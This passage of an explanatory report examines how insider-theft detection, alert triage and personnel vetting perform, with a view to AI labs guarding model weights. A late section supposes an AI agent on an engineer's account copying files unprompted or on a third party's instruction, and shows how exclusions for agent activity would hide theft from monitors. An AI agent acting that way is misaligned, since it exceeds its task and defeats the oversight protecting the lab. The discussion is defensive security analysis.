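The new system is a large improvement on a very weak baseline. The data contains about 153 user-days for each calendar day, so the simpler system was flagging more than half of all harmless user-days. The new one flags about 4 percent, which would still produce about 200 false flags a day at a lab with 5,000 staff. The rate would have to be roughly 1,000 times lower for half of the invented lab's flags to be true.

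The results look better when counted by person. The paper reports that 58 percent of the people the new system flagged were malicious. Its figures imply that the 252 users include all 70 malicious users in the release, who make up 28 percent of the group. The system flagged 57 of them, along with 42 of the 182 innocent users. If only one user in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would mean that about 0.4 percent of flagged users were malicious.

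Requiring more evidence also delays alerts. In a separate simulation the researchers built, the average time to a confirmed alert rose from about 16 steps to 53. They recommend blocking the riskiest actions immediately and using the slower alerts for investigation. This seems right for model weights, since a thief may need only one transfer.

Some thefts never produce a second kind of evidence. *OrgForge-IT* uses a similar two-signal rule, which cannot catch a careless employee whose only mistake is leaving a credential in code. The benchmark needs a separate scan to find such cases.

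Kausar and colleagues also vary the threshold from person to person. Administrators have a higher threshold than ordinary staff, and a confirmed false alarm raises the threshold of the person it concerned. Both rules spare innocent people with unusual jobs from repeated inquiries. But administrators often have the widest access, so a lab that copied this design would apply the least scrutiny to some of the people able to steal the most. A thief who knew about the second rule could also raise their own threshold by setting off a few harmless alarms before stealing anything.

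### Thefts planted in real company logs

A false-positive rate is more convincing when the innocent employees are real, because simulated employees show only the unusual behavior their programmers included. Maloof and Stephens (2007) used real employees to test a prototype called ELICIT. They collected 284 days of traffic from a company's internal network, covering more than 3,900 users and 91 million actions such as reading, searching and printing. They were looking for people who use their legitimate access to gather information unrelated to their work.

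ELICIT had 76 detectors. One raised an alert if someone searched for a word such as "proprietary", and another if someone printed a document on a different floor from their office. A Bayesian network combined the alerts into a threat score between 0 and 1 for each user. Three experts who had worked on real insider cases supplied many of the probabilities, because the researchers had no records of real thefts on the monitored computer network.

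A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then acted out thefts based on public cases such as Aldrich Ames's. In one scenario, a disgruntled employee about to leave collected many sensitive documents. The researchers did not know what the red team had planned. With the threshold at 0.5, ELICIT flagged the insider on 16 of the 19 days when one was active (84 percent). It also flagged an average of 23 of the 1,548 people active each day, a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent per user-day. At the same rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 74 false flags a day.

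ELICIT's ranking was much better than this suggests, placing the insider first or second on 15 of the 19 days. An analyst who checked only the top two names each day would have caught almost as many thefts as one who checked all 23 or so. But on every day without a thief, both names would belong to innocent people, which adds up to about 500 reviews in a year of 250 working days.

The 84 percent figure leaves out two of the red team's eight thefts because a misconfigured computer sent their traffic around the sensors. ELICIT detected five of the other six. Excluding an accident is reasonable when testing the detectors, but a real thief could also avoid the sensors, so a lab might prefer to count five out of eight.

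ELICIT completely missed the theft most relevant to an AI lab, in which an employee took proprietary software from an internal repository. No detector covered that server because the researchers had concentrated on documents. A lab that monitored its document store but not its code repository would make the same mistake.

People in non-technical administrative jobs made up 10 percent of users but caused 39 percent of false alarms, almost six times the rate of other users. Maloof and Stephens explain that these employees use the network heavily and work with many departments, which is behavior that several of the detectors flag. At an AI lab, the same might be true of executive assistants or engineers who support many research teams.

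DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, later paid for a longer test. Its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program began in the summer of 2011, according to Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011). PRODIGAL was one of the systems built for the program. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, covers 16 months of data from about 5,500 real computer users at an unnamed organization. An independent red team added 54 cases of fake malicious activity, based on 28 scenarios, to some of these users' records. The researchers did not see the details in advance.

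PRODIGAL combined many detectors into one ranking, whose monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. The best single detector usually did slightly better, but it changed from month to month and the researchers could identify it only afterwards. The combined ranking generally beat detectors designed for particular crimes. On three planted thefts that used screenshots, it had AUCs of 0.81, 0.99 and 0.93, while a detector built to find intellectual property theft scored 0.98 on one and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on each of the other two. This is a reason to be cautious about basing detection rules on past thefts.

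AUC can also make a detector look worse than it is. In October 2012, the red team planted two conspiracies, each with three employees who were secretly starting a company together. The best detector that month had an AUC of 0.98, so among about 150,000 user-days, roughly 3,000 harmless ones ranked above a typical malicious one. But the highest-ranked malicious user-day from one conspiracy was 13th on the list, and the highest-ranked from the other was 17th. An analyst needs only one good lead per theft and can find the rest by investigating that person. Goldberg and colleagues accept that AUC may be a poor measure here, and also counted how many malicious user-days appeared near the top of the list.

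The PRODIGAL tests could not measure the system's true precision or false-positive rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were thieves. This matters less for the false-positive rate than for precision, because a lab can calculate an upper limit on the false-positive rate without knowing which of its staff are thieves. If a system flags 100 of 5,000 employees, at most 100 innocent people have been flagged, so the false-positive rate is at most about 2 percent.

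The strongest claim for behavioral analytics comes from Google, where Kantchelian and colleagues say that their system, Facade, has an extremely low false-positive rate and is, as far as they know, the first of its kind precise enough for use in a very large organization. Facade learns from ordinary activity logs and needs no examples of attacks. It can also score employees who joined and documents created after it was trained, so it doesn't need months of history on a new employee. The evaluation used simulated attackers and real innocent staff. A smaller lab might not match Google's results, because Facade relies partly on comparing people with their peers, and a small company has fewer peers.

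### Volunteers who play thieves

Planted activity still depends on someone's assumptions about how a thief behaves. Another approach is to give ordinary people a reason to steal and watch what they do. The BAIT experiment had 795 participants act in simulated insider scenarios, far more people than any red team has. But someone who steals in a simulation doesn't risk their career or prison, so they may take much less care to hide the theft.

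The American research organization MITRE (2024) ran a study with benign, malicious and "super malicious" participants. Researchers recorded what participants did on their computers and asked them to explain their decisions. MITRE identified many warning signs in how people searched for and collected information, and found that these differed little between remote and office workers. It also concluded that anomaly detection and data-loss-prevention software did not help detect insider risk.

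This seems to contradict the ELICIT results, although one of ELICIT's two authors worked at MITRE. The two sets of findings may be compatible. ELICIT measured unusual activity, but experts had chosen which activities to measure, and several detectors compared what people looked at with their jobs. A system that flags anything unusual lacks that guidance. MITRE also favors combinations of specific signs. Its conclusion is still a warning to any lab that plans to buy a general anomaly detector and use it as is.

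### What simulated insiders can and cannot show

Researchers use synthetic data because companies rarely share their logs, which contain private information about staff, and because real thefts are too few to train or test a detector. Gelman and colleagues argue that generated logs avoid the privacy problem and can still keep threats rare. *OrgForge-IT* adds that researchers know for certain who is guilty in a simulation, whereas a real company's logs may contain thieves whom nobody has caught.

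Its author, Jeffrey Flynt, also criticizes much of the existing synthetic data. CERT's logs have no chat threads or identity-provider records, which a modern company produces in large numbers. If a language model writes all the records, one message may place an incident at 3 a.m. and another may place the same incident at 9 a.m. Flynt's simulator avoids this by setting the facts with ordinary code and using language models only to write the text.

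Consistent data can still make detection too easy. Flynt cites a newer simulated dataset, ChimeraLog, on which existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.99 on CERT's data. Kausar and colleagues' system also did worse when they moved from their own simulation to CERT's, with its F1 for identifying malicious people falling from 0.90 to 0.68. Researchers who build both a detector and the simulated thieves used to test it may unintentionally create thieves that the detector can catch.

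Settings that work in one organization may also fail in another. Kausar and colleagues trained an email classifier on messages from the energy company Enron and tested it on 2,000 artificial emails about managing facilities, 300 of them suspicious. At the threshold chosen for Enron, it flagged none of the 2,000, and at a much lower threshold it flagged all of them. It worked well only after further training on emails like the new ones. An AI lab that buys a detector tuned on a bank's data should expect similar problems and test the detector on its own logs before relying on it.

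Simulated thieves also tend to behave in ways that make them easier to study than real ones. ELICIT's red team could not mix ordinary work with stealing during a session, because the researchers needed to separate the two afterwards. The red team in the ADAMS test limited each planted case to one calendar month, partly because CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. Ding's uploads continued for about a year. A one-month test could show whether a system detects some of his individual uploads, but not whether it would detect the longer pattern.

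Synthetic tests are therefore better for rejecting a detector than for approving one. If a system cannot find CERT's thieves, or flags a quarter of CERT's innocent employees, a lab has little reason to try it on real people. If it passes, the lab could follow the ADAMS design by running it on its own logs and asking a separate team to plant thefts, including slow thefts and thefts of weights and code. Even so, a system that caught 18 of 20 planted thefts could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, and that range would apply only to the kinds of theft the team had thought of.

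## Monitoring programs in daily operation

The staff of a monitoring program have to review alerts every day for years, and most of them will never encounter a thief. A red team, by contrast, can plant a theft in a company's logs and leave after a month. The US government has required insider-risk programs since 2011, and its manuals and audits describe how they operate and how they fail. Corporate security teams publish more numbers, although most of their alerts concern outside attackers.

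### Rules for agencies and contractors

Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks led President Barack Obama to sign Executive Order 13587 in October 2011. According to the White House, each agency with a classified network had to put a senior official in charge of sharing and protecting its classified information, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order also established the National Insider Threat Task Force, led jointly by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. Obama issued the detailed requirements a year later in the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012).

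The 26 minimum standards cover the senior official, the program's own staff, training for everyone else, access to records, monitoring of computer use, and analysis and response. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet them and draws on experience with more than 97 departments and agencies.

The monitoring covers much more than the logs that most detectors used in the controlled tests. On every device that handles national security information, an agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture the screen, keep the full content of emails and chats, and copy the files a person works on. Analysts also set rules that raise alerts, which the task force calls triggers. Everyone with a clearance signs an agreement accepting the monitoring, and a banner on the network repeats the warning. The standards don't require monitoring on unclassified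 networks, though some agencies monitor those too.

A parallel rule, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, requires private companies with cleared staff to run their own insider-threat programs. It applies to an AI lab only if the lab's staff work with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees more than 10,000 of these companies, and DCSA's *Insider Threat* groups their duties under five headings that closely follow the federal standards. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of its required contractor site inspections, according to HSToday's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed*.

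### From first flag to closure

Each program centers on a hub, an office that brings together personnel, security, counterintelligence and computer records. If a cleared analyst prints 600 pages at 11 p.m. and triggers an alert, someone at the hub first checks whether the alert is accurate and looks for an explanation. The personnel file may show, for example, that the analyst moved last week to a team preparing for a court case. The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends that hubs have basic facts such as job title, supervisor and start date because they can explain an apparent anomaly and make an inquiry unnecessary.

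If no explanation turns up and the alert passes the agency's threshold, the hub or a separate office of trained investigators opens a preliminary inquiry. Written procedures limit what the investigators may do, to protect the analyst's privacy, whistleblowers and evidence for a later prosecution. The hub can then send the case to the FBI. Section 811 of a 1994 law requires agencies to do so when classified information may have reached a foreign power. Lesser matters go to the security office, the personnel department or the employee assistance program.

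The hub records each indicator and response and usually follows the case until the other office reports the outcome. This record is valuable for estimating false positives because it links the original alert to what investigators found. Most programs also set deadlines.

The task force's very broad list of useful personnel records includes performance reviews and travel vouchers, but also mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. A hub analyst who finds a discrimination complaint beside an odd login may read it as a sign of a grudge, though such a complaint isn't a sign of espionage.

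Hubs also depend on reports from colleagues, which vary widely in quality. In HSToday's *Four Reasons Why It Will Be Harder to Catch the Next Insider*, the psychologist Judy Philipson cites an official indicator that relies on staff to notice "extensive" copying that may exceed job requirements. A colleague who doesn't know the person's workload can't judge this. Philipson argues that vague wording produces more reports and more false positives, and that coworkers scrutinize disliked people more closely than likeable ones. A hub that treats each report as independent evidence may therefore count one person's unpopularity several times.

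### What the auditors found

GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) found that the Defense Department components it examined had begun to put the minimum standards into practice, for instance by training everyone with a clearance. GAO's *Protecting Against Insider Threats at DOD* (2015) compared the department's efforts with a longer framework of 25 key elements and found that they did not match it. Both the standards and the framework concern what a program contains, so an agency could satisfy them all without learning how many of its flags were correct.

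Defense hubs must report an incident to a central analysis center if it meets any of 13 thresholds, which include violence, unauthorized disclosure, terrorism and questionable allegiance. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) covers 215 incidents from five hubs. The auditors judged that 200 met a threshold and that the hubs had failed to report 85 of these by March 2021.

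| Hub | Incidents that met a threshold | Not passed on | Passed on after more than six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 54 | 9 | 33 |
| Navy | 67 | 26 | 18 |
| Marine Corps | 30 | 23 | 0 |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| Defense Health Agency | 24 | 15 | 0 |

The last column leaves out 13 incidents for which the Navy and the Defense Health Agency had not recorded a starting date. Of the 102 with known dates, half took more than six months and eight took more than two years. The Army passed on most of its incidents but did so slowly, while the Marine Corps passed on few but did so quickly, so a manager who saw only the share passed on or only the time taken would be misled about either hub.

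The auditors chose a mixture of reported and unreported incidents, so 85 out of 200 is not an estimate for the whole department. But the individual failures are serious. One logistics employee had become hostile, had changed markedly in personality and performance, and had written to senior managers idealizing Edward Snowden. The hub reported this only in June 2022, after the audit. Army officials told the auditors that a domestic violence case was not high risk, although their own tracking system labeled it high risk.

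In another case, the Navy hub decided not to report a person whose criminal charges had been dismissed and who had shown no further worrying behavior. The auditors disagreed because the threshold for criminal conduct makes no exception for dismissed charges. The rule is consistent, but it sends the names of people who may be innocent to a central database. DoD OIG mainly recommended more complete and faster reporting. If auditors criticize hubs only for failing to report, hubs will learn to report more people.

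Nearly all the unreported incidents the auditors describe involve violence, threats, sexual offenses or misconduct, and hardly any involve the theft of information. A hub could therefore be right about all 200 incidents without finding anyone who stole information. The figures on threats to colleagues may be useful to an employer, but an AI lab that wants to protect its weights can't use them to estimate precision.

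Other published figures have similar gaps.

- In a 2019 article, DCMA, the Defense Contract Management Agency, counted 292 reports since its program began. After evaluation, many did not represent a credible threat, and staff closed them or sent them to ordinary managers. Some of the people reported needed help, and returned to full productivity once they had received it. DCMA did not say how many reports were correct.
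- For fiscal year 2017, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, listed 10,230 reports of adverse information about contractors, among 814,000 who were eligible for access. This is roughly one report for every 80 people. It also listed 56 interim suspensions in process, equal to about 0.5 percent of the reports.
- DCSA received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. These reports concern approaches by outsiders, so a serious one may mean that an employee did exactly the right thing by reporting it.

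The 0.5 percent is not a precision, because adverse information includes much besides insider harm, some of the suspensions may have come from earlier reports, and a suspension does not prove guilt. To calculate precision, an agency would have to publish, for the same group of flags, how many it closed as harmless and how many led to a confirmed theft.

### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied a huge number of classified documents before he fled in 2013. Officials told The New York Times in 2014 that he had collected files with automated software, and that someone had questioned his activity at least once. He was a systems administrator, and he explained the copying as network maintenance. Reuters had reported in 2013 that the agency had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software at his site in Hawaii.

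His explanation worked for the same reason that Ding's did at Google. Administrators do copy large numbers of files, so both the question and his answer seemed ordinary. The National Insider Threat Task Force now advises agencies to monitor administrators more closely than other users and to keep the details of triggers from the computer staff who install the monitoring software. Kausar and colleagues tested the opposite approach, setting a higher threshold for administrators. The government's approach will produce more false positives among administrators, but a lab can reduce the number of administrators who have this access.

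Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified documents on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, members of his unit saw him taking notes on classified material in September 2022. In October, superiors told him to stop searching through intelligence he didn't need. In January 2023, a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job, and he still kept his access.

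Each of these signs is weak on its own, since many people must have been warned about careless notes without ever leaking anything. The combination, which could be seen without sophisticated software, is more telling because few harmless people will go back to the same material after two warnings.

The Air Force's inspector general concluded in December 2023 that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact. Colleagues who expect a report to ruin an innocent person's career will report less often, and the program will miss more of the guilty. The earlier calculations left out this effect of false positives. A lab known to check the facts quietly after a first report might hear about a real thief sooner.

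The Pentagon issued new rules on classified information in the months after the arrest. Most of them concerned steps that it should have taken long before, according to Federal News Network's *Is the Defense Department getting serious about insider threats?*

### The FBI's failed prediction tool

For a time, the FBI tried to predict which of its employees would turn malicious. Patrick Reidy, then its chief information security officer, said the resulting system was statistically worse than random. *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013) quotes his account, which gives no error rates and does not explain how the bureau tested the system. It is still a rare admission by an organization with excellent data on its staff and strong reasons to want such a system to work.

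Several readers of Schneier's post objected that a tool that does worse than chance must contain information, so the FBI could have reversed its answers. They were right in theory, but reversing the answers would hardly help when thieves are rare. Suppose a tool flags 1 percent of harmless staff and 0.5 percent of thieves. The reversed tool flags 99 percent of harmless staff and 99.5 percent of thieves. Its likelihood ratio is 99.5/99, or about 1.005, which is slightly better than chance. At the invented lab, the reversed tool would flag almost everyone, and a flag would raise the probability that someone is a thief from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 995.

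Reidy concluded that organizations should start with deterrence instead of prediction or detection. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the original article, in which Reidy describes "rumble strips", reminders that the agency has policies on data and pays attention to how employees use it. Just as rumble strips on a road make a noise when a driver drifts out of the lane, an office computer might display a prompt for a reason when somebody copies restricted files to a new place.

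Unlike a flag, a reminder of this kind doesn't accuse anyone, so in the formula for acting on a doubtful flag, the harm to an innocent person is only a few seconds of irritation. If a message costs $1 of a researcher's time and would prevent an average loss of $10,000 when the person is a thief, it is worth showing to anyone with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one. At the invented lab, that is everyone who touches the restricted files. However, the $10,000 figure is a guess, and researchers who see the message 20 times a day will click through it without reading.

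Deterrence can't fully replace detection. Employees will soon learn if nobody checks the logs, and a determined spy may not care about a warning. Another of Schneier's readers worried that making an office uncomfortable for insiders would mostly cause resentment. This is a real danger at a company whose engineers can easily get another job, so it matters whether the reminder reads like help or a threat.

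### Alert fatigue in corporate security teams

Many companies have a security operations center, a team that reviews alerts from all their detection tools. In *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts described false-positive rates close to the figure in the title. That figure reflects the analysts' impression of the share of alarms that are false, not a count, and it does not show how often harmless activity triggers an alarm.

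*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites another team's measurements from an operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent of the alerts, or about two to 13 a day, came from successful attacks. Another 27 percent came from failed attempts, and 49 percent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Precision was therefore 0.01 percent for successful attacks and about 27 percent for attacks of any kind. It was at least 76 percent if a rule counts as correct whenever it matches what its author described.

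The 49 percent most resemble the innocent researcher with a deadline. In these cases, the rules worked as intended, and the person had done the unusual thing. Better software for recognizing file copies would not have removed these alerts, because it would not have shown why the person copied the files.

Risk-based alerting is a popular way to handle the volume of alerts. Instead of reviewing each alert separately, a team gives it a risk score that also depends on the alerts around it. Companies that adopted the method have reported large improvements, such as 80 percent fewer alerts, but this evidence was mostly anecdotal. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test.

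They scored each alert on five grounds:

- the severity that the rule's author had assigned
- the number of alerts on the same machine at about the same time
- the number of different kinds of alert there
- how rare that kind of alert was
- how irregularly it occurred

The researchers tested the scores on eight sets of alerts, seven from simulated networks and one from a real company where they staged an attack. For each set, they chose the weights from the results on the other seven, so that the weights were not tuned on the same alerts used to test them.

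The combined score had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. The best single predictor was the variety of alerts within an hour, at 0.87. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from the attack. An analyst who reviewed the top tenth of the combined ranking would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 in the top tenth by severity. This would save the analyst a lot of work, but the top tenth still contains 919 alerts, and fewer than 5 percent of them came from the attack.

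On average, rarity did no better than chance, which seems to count against any detector that looks for unusual events, but the results varied between sets. In one set, 98 percent of the alerts came from the attack, so a rare alert was likely to be harmless. In the two sets with the smallest share of attack alerts, rarity scored 0.99 and 0.40. The study measured how rare a type of alert was, not how unusual an employee's behavior was, so it doesn't refute behavioral analytics, though it does suggest that unusualness alone is a poor reason for suspicion.

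The method would need changes before it could catch an insider. Uetz and colleagues simulated outsiders who broke in, took control of machines and moved through the network, which sets off several kinds of alert in quick succession. Ding, by contrast, copied a few pages at a time for about a year. Counting alerts over one minute, or the different kinds of alert over one hour, would do little to help detect such slow copying. Most of the data also lacked usernames, so the researchers grouped alerts by machine instead of by person.

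The best version is also slow because it uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring. A team has to wait half an hour or more for the result, which may be too long if someone is sending out the weights. With earlier alerts only, the average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone.

### How exclusions accumulate

Analysts who are tired of false alarms usually add an exclusion, which makes a detection rule ignore a particular program, file or account. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to exclusions afterwards. Companies rarely publish their detection rules, so the researchers used SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules contributed by security specialists from many organizations. They examined 8,234 changes to 2,355 rules over nine years and wrote a program to recognize changes that made a rule ignore more. One researcher also labeled 120 changes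 by hand. Of the changes the program identified as exclusions, 83 percent were exclusions, and the program found an estimated 91 percent of all exclusions.

Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended the period with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. About half of the removals happened within the first six months, and hardly any happened after two years.

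The researchers suggest that people review a rule when it produces an annoying alert, but have no reason to look at it again once they have excluded the cause and the alerts stop. They also found no sign that contributors were more careful with important rules. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack method.

Many exclusions are easy to abuse. An ordinary user could satisfy 64 percent of those that name a file or folder by choosing the right filename. Another 33 percent required special privileges. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend first reviewing the broad exclusions that anyone can satisfy, about 12 percent, and leaving alone the narrow ones that require privileges.

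SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to complaints from many networks, whereas a single firm managing its own rules may be better or worse at removing old exclusions. SigmaHQ's rules also target intruders rather than employees. But the problem could easily be worse with insiders, because they know which programs their colleagues use and may know which ones the security team ignores.

Suppose a lab has a rule that flags any transfer of more than 50 gigabytes. A program called "ckpt-sync" moves saved copies of models between the lab's own servers all day, so an analyst excludes everything with that name from the rule. An engineer who wants to steal the weights can then give a different program the same name. Excluding only transfers that end on a server the lab controls would be much safer. The lab could also put an expiry date on each exclusion and rerun its simulated thefts after each new exclusion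 to check that the rule still catches them.

The false-positive rate falls whenever an analyst adds an exclusion, so a manager who watches only that rate will see steady improvement. The program may also be detecting a smaller share of real thefts, and nobody would notice unless the lab tested it with simulated ones.

### What an AI lab can borrow

The government's program depends on conditions that most AI labs don't have. People on a classified network have clearances, documents carry markings, and rules define who needs to know what. A trigger can therefore be written to flag an analyst who reads about an unrelated country. Researchers at a lab often read other teams' code to find ideas, so the same kind of trigger would flag the most curious people.

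Working hours are even less informative. If 2,000 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff work after midnight at least once a year, this indicator has a precision of at most 5 in 2,000, or 0.25 percent, even if all five thieves do it. Unfamiliar software is a better indicator on a network where administrators approve each program than at a lab where engineers install new packages every day. A researcher who sets up a new tool may trigger several different rules within an hour, which is the pattern Uetz and colleagues found most useful for recognizing an attack.

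Large transfers can still be a useful indicator if the rule considers where the data goes. Moving a terabyte from a training cluster to an evaluation cluster is normal work, but moving it to an account outside the company is unusual even at a lab. A lab can also do as the government does and reserve its heaviest monitoring for a few systems, such as the servers that hold the weights, where the range of normal activity is narrow enough for a strict rule. Recording every researcher's keystrokes would collect a great deal of private material that would still be hard to interpret.

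The hub is probably the easiest part to copy. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has also published advice on forming an insider-threat team from several disciplines, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues New Guidance to Address Insider Threats*. A lab's most useful records may be mundane ones, such as project assignments, launch dates, on-call schedules and lists of approved computing jobs. They could explain many odd logins and large transfers without anyone opening a personnel file. Half of the alerts in the operations center that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite had a business explanation, and a lab could check for such explanations automatically before an analyst sees an employee's name.

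Labs should also review what their monitoring analysts look at. Some agencies have supervisors, peers or outsiders do this because the analysts can read their colleagues' messages. At a lab, the analysts may also be able to see nearly every company secret.

### When an AI agent uses an employee's account

The National Insider Threat Task Force defines a user as an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf. Including processes made little difference when they were routine jobs like nightly backups. But an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments can open files, install tools and move data in ways that resemble a person's work. If it uses an engineer's credentials, the log records its actions as the engineer's.

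Calculating a personal baseline shows how much this could matter. The engineer in the earlier example opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. If the engineer steals 500 files on top of the usual 40, the score is 500/10, or 50, which any threshold would catch. Now suppose that on half of all days the engineer also runs an agent that opens 2,000 files. The average rises to 1,040 and the standard deviation to about 1,000. On a day without the agent, the same theft brings the total to 540 files. This is half a standard deviation below the average, so the system would treat it as a quiet day.

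In the first weeks, before the baseline adjusts, each engineer who starts using an agent would set off an alert, and so would most of the team if they all started together. Analysts under pressure would be tempted to exclude the agent's activity. One of the public rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe already ignores any account whose name marks it as a machine. A similar exclusion for agents would let a thief have an agent collect the files without setting off an alert.

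A lab can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own account and recording who started it, on what task and with what permissions. The software can then compare the engineer's activity with their past activity, and the agent's activity with that of other agents on similar tasks. An agent's account can also have much narrower access than its owner's, since it needs only the files for one job. When an alert goes off, the analyst still has to find out whether the engineer asked for the copying, the agent did it unprompted, or someone else instructed the agent. In the last two cases, a flag on the engineer is a false positive, even though the agent did copy the files.

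## Personnel screening, its coverage and its accuracy

Employers screen people before giving them access, looking into their past to decide whether to trust them, and may keep checking afterwards. Monitoring can start only once someone has access. The share of people screened, such as 95 percent of those who can reach a lab's weights, measures coverage but doesn't show whether the screening would identify a thief.

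If thieves are as likely as anyone else to have been screened, the share of thieves that screening stops equals its coverage times its sensitivity. Suppose a check would expose one future thief in ten. At 95 percent coverage, it would stop 9.5 percent of thieves. Full coverage would raise that to only 10 percent, while doubling the check's sensitivity would raise it to 19 percent at 95 percent coverage.

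Coverage is much easier to measure than accuracy, and organizations often measure only coverage. According to the Government Accountability Office, the US government had enrolled about three-quarters of its eligible national security workforce in automated record checks by March 2021, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed how well the program performed.

### Who counts as screened

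Coverage is the fraction of people in a group who have a current check. A lab has some choice in what it counts as a current check and whom it includes in the group. In the earlier example, 19 of the 20 people who may copy a lab's weights had a check from the past six months, and the exception was a contractor. Suppose the lab also rents servers from a cloud company where 30 engineers could reach the weights, and the lab has seen current checks for only six of them. The lab could then correctly report any of these figures.

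| Group | Check counts if passed | Screened | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | At any time | 4,900 | 5,000 | 98% |
| All staff | In the past five years | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% |
| All staff | In the past six months | 450 | 5,000 | 9% |
| People the lab allows to copy the weights | In the past six months | 19 | 20 | 95% |
| Contractors among those 20 | In the past six months | 0 | 1 | 0% |
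| Those 20 plus the cloud engineers | In the past six months | 25 | 50 | 50% |

The last row is the most useful for protecting model weights, but it is also the hardest to fill in because the lab has to ask another company about that company's employees. The 9 percent may be sensible, even if it looks alarming, because most staff can't reach anything that would justify a check twice a year.

US government figures vary in the same way. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials, oversees federal vetting. According to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, agencies had enrolled 78 percent of all vetted staff in continuous vetting (automated checks that run all the time) in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. The figure was 54 percent among "public trust" staff, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Among national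 security staff, it had reached 100 percent two years earlier, according to the council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024).

The 54 percent coverage figure may soon rise even if no one new is enrolled, because agencies are recounting their public trust staff after cuts to the federal workforce and the council expects a lower total.

A screening program's coverage rate also depends on whether it is measured against people with access or everyone eligible. In early 2024, about 2.4 million people at the Defense Department had a clearance and were using it, while another 2.8 million were eligible but had no access. A program that covered only the first group would reach everyone with access but 46 percent of everyone eligible.

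The number of people counted as screened can also mislead, because many start work before their check is finished. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* puts the share at roughly 80 percent, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. These workers have passed an initial review of their forms, fingerprints and the most informative records, while the full investigation continues. A lab that did the same would have to decide whether to count a new engineer as screened before the full investigation is finished.

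Checks also become dated, and programs differ in how often they repeat them. Secret clearance holders used to be reinvestigated every ten years and Top Secret holders every five. RAND wanted labs to repeat their checks every six months for the most sensitive staff. In April 2026, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended scheduled reinvestigations for cleared contractor staff, who now submit a new questionnaire every five years and undergo continuous vetting in between. Whether their check is current now depends mostly on whether the vetting software is still running.

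### What each kind of check examines

A commercial background check is mainly a search of existing records. The screening company confirms the applicant's identity, looks for criminal convictions, and contacts former employers and universities. For some jobs it also checks credit history or sanctions lists. Someone who has never been caught will usually pass. A researcher who grew up abroad may also pass because the company can find few records about them.

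A security clearance determines whether a person is eligible for access to classified information. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, distinguishes this from suitability for government work and from permission to enter buildings or use computer systems. Applicants for a clearance fill in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. DCSA carries out around 2 million background investigations a year for clearances and other purposes.

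Officials then apply thirteen federal guidelines, known as SEAD-4, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, sexual behavior, personal conduct, outside activities, the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems. Officials consider the person as a whole, so they treat debts from a hospital stay as less serious than debts from gambling.

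Much of this list resembles the indicators from old spy cases and has the same weakness, because debt and heavy drinking are far more common than espionage. But an official can refuse a clearance because an applicant's large unexplained debts are a risk, without accusing the applicant of spying or believing they have done anything wrong. Most of the people refused will therefore be people who would never have stolen anything, even if every official applies the guidelines correctly.

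A lab can obtain clearances only if a government agency needs it to handle classified information. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens are eligible.

Continuous vetting repeats part of this work automatically. As DCSA describes the process, software pulls data from criminal, terrorism and financial databases and from public records, and raises alerts. Staff assess whether each alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators gather the facts, and officials then suspend, revoke or uphold the person's clearance. A later version added foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. None of these sources would show an engineer uploading files to a personal cloud account, so continuous vetting complements log monitoring but can't replace it.

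### What continuous vetting finds

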